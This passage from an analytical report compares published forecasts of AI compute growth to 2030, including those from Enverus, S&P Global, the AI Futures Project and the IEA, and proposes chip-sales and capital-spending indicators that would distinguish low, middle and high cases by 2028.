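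The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more optimistic, concluding that compute per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy. Factories and power plants may be able to supply that much, but a developer would also have to outbid nearly everyone else who wants the chips. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit training could provide a one-time gain of up to a factor of 2.7.

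### Published projections in which growth slows

Several other forecasts also have growth slowing before 2030. They use different units, so the table converts each to growth in the world's installed computing power from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, with the starting stock and efficiency gains of the three cases:

| Projection | What it forecasts | Implied growth in installed computing power |
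|---|---|---|
| Low case | – | 7× |
| Enverus | 25 gigawatts of AI chips made in 2030 | 9× |
| S&P Global | AI infrastructure revenue growing 31% a year | 16× |
| Middle case | – | 16× |
| AI Futures Project, revised | 300 gigawatts in use by 2030 | 16× |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 435 gigawatts in use by 2030 | 24× |
| High case | – | 41× |

Europe 2031 cites the original forecast of 435 gigawatts by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's page gives the revised figure of 300 gigawatts. Europe 2031 extends the revised forecast to about 370 gigawatts in 2031. It projects that yearly growth in power capacity will fall from 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold in 2031, mainly because of the shortage of EUV machines.

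That result depends on how much of the machines' capacity goes to AI. Europe 2031 checks its forecast by assuming a share of half, which gives 390 to 430 gigawatts. At the 30 percent share Enverus expects, the same machines give only about 230 to 260 gigawatts. The 370-gigawatt forecast therefore requires AI companies to take much more capacity from other chip buyers than Enverus thinks they will.

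Enverus gives a range of 18 to 35 gigawatts for production in 2030, up from 1.2 in 2023. Multiplying the units sold in 2023, according to Epoch AI's sales data, by each chip's rated power gives 1.1 gigawatts, so Enverus seems to be counting the power of the chips alone, without cooling or networks. The same calculation gives nearly 4 gigawatts for 2024. At the growth rates Epoch AI reports for computing power, less the gain in efficiency, production would reach roughly 14 gigawatts in 2026. On this estimate, more than half of the growth to 25 gigawatts, a figure within Enverus's range, has already happened, and production would less than double in the next four years, a much sharper slowdown than the seven-year average suggests.

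S&P Global (2026) forecasts revenue instead of chips. It expects sales of AI infrastructure for training to rise from $127 billion in 2025 to $336 billion in 2030, and sales of infrastructure for running trained models to rise from $101 billion to $532 billion. The table is based on performance per dollar doubling every two years. Training revenue grows only 21 percent a year in this forecast, which would slow the growth of training compute more than that of total compute.

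*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from OpenAI's own forecasts of its compute spending. The projected compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The projected slowdown is useful evidence because OpenAI has good reason to present investors with ambitious plans. But the forecasts cover only one company's budget, so they are weak evidence of how many chips the industry can make.

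The IEA's projection is lower than any of these. If the tripling it describes runs from 2025 to 2030, data centres that used 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 would use 90 at the end of the decade, less than in the low case. For that to happen, companies would have to buy far fewer chips after 2026 than they do now. The comparison is rough, because the IEA forecasts electricity consumption, while the other figures are for installed capacity.

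### What would separate the cases by 2028

The most informative number should be the growth in quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, from the second quarter of 2026 to the second quarter of 2028. Sales would rise 1.8-fold in the low case, 3.5-fold in the middle case and 6.3-fold in the high case. Two years covers at least one full change of chip generation, which matters because sales of computing power rise in bursts.

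Adjacent cases differ by a factor of about 1.8 to 1.9. Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's quarterly sales are usually within about 20 percent, which is accurate enough to tell the cases apart. Random variation in the sales themselves is a bigger problem. If sales follow a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.3, as computer hardware costs roughly do, the two-year total would typically differ from its trend by a factor of 1.5. A 3.5-fold rise would cast doubt on the high case, but a 2.5-fold rise would not rule out either the low or the middle case.

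The size of the largest site would be a poor test of the three cases, even though it gets more attention. If the largest site keeps its present share of the world's chips, the cases give it 2.8, 3.2 and 3.8 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then, but one company can easily build a site that differs from the trend by as much as the cases differ from each other.

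Capital spending would give an earlier signal, because the largest buyers usually publish their plans for the year in January and February, before the chips arrive. The three cases imply spending of about $1 trillion, $1.7 trillion and $2.8 trillion for 2028.
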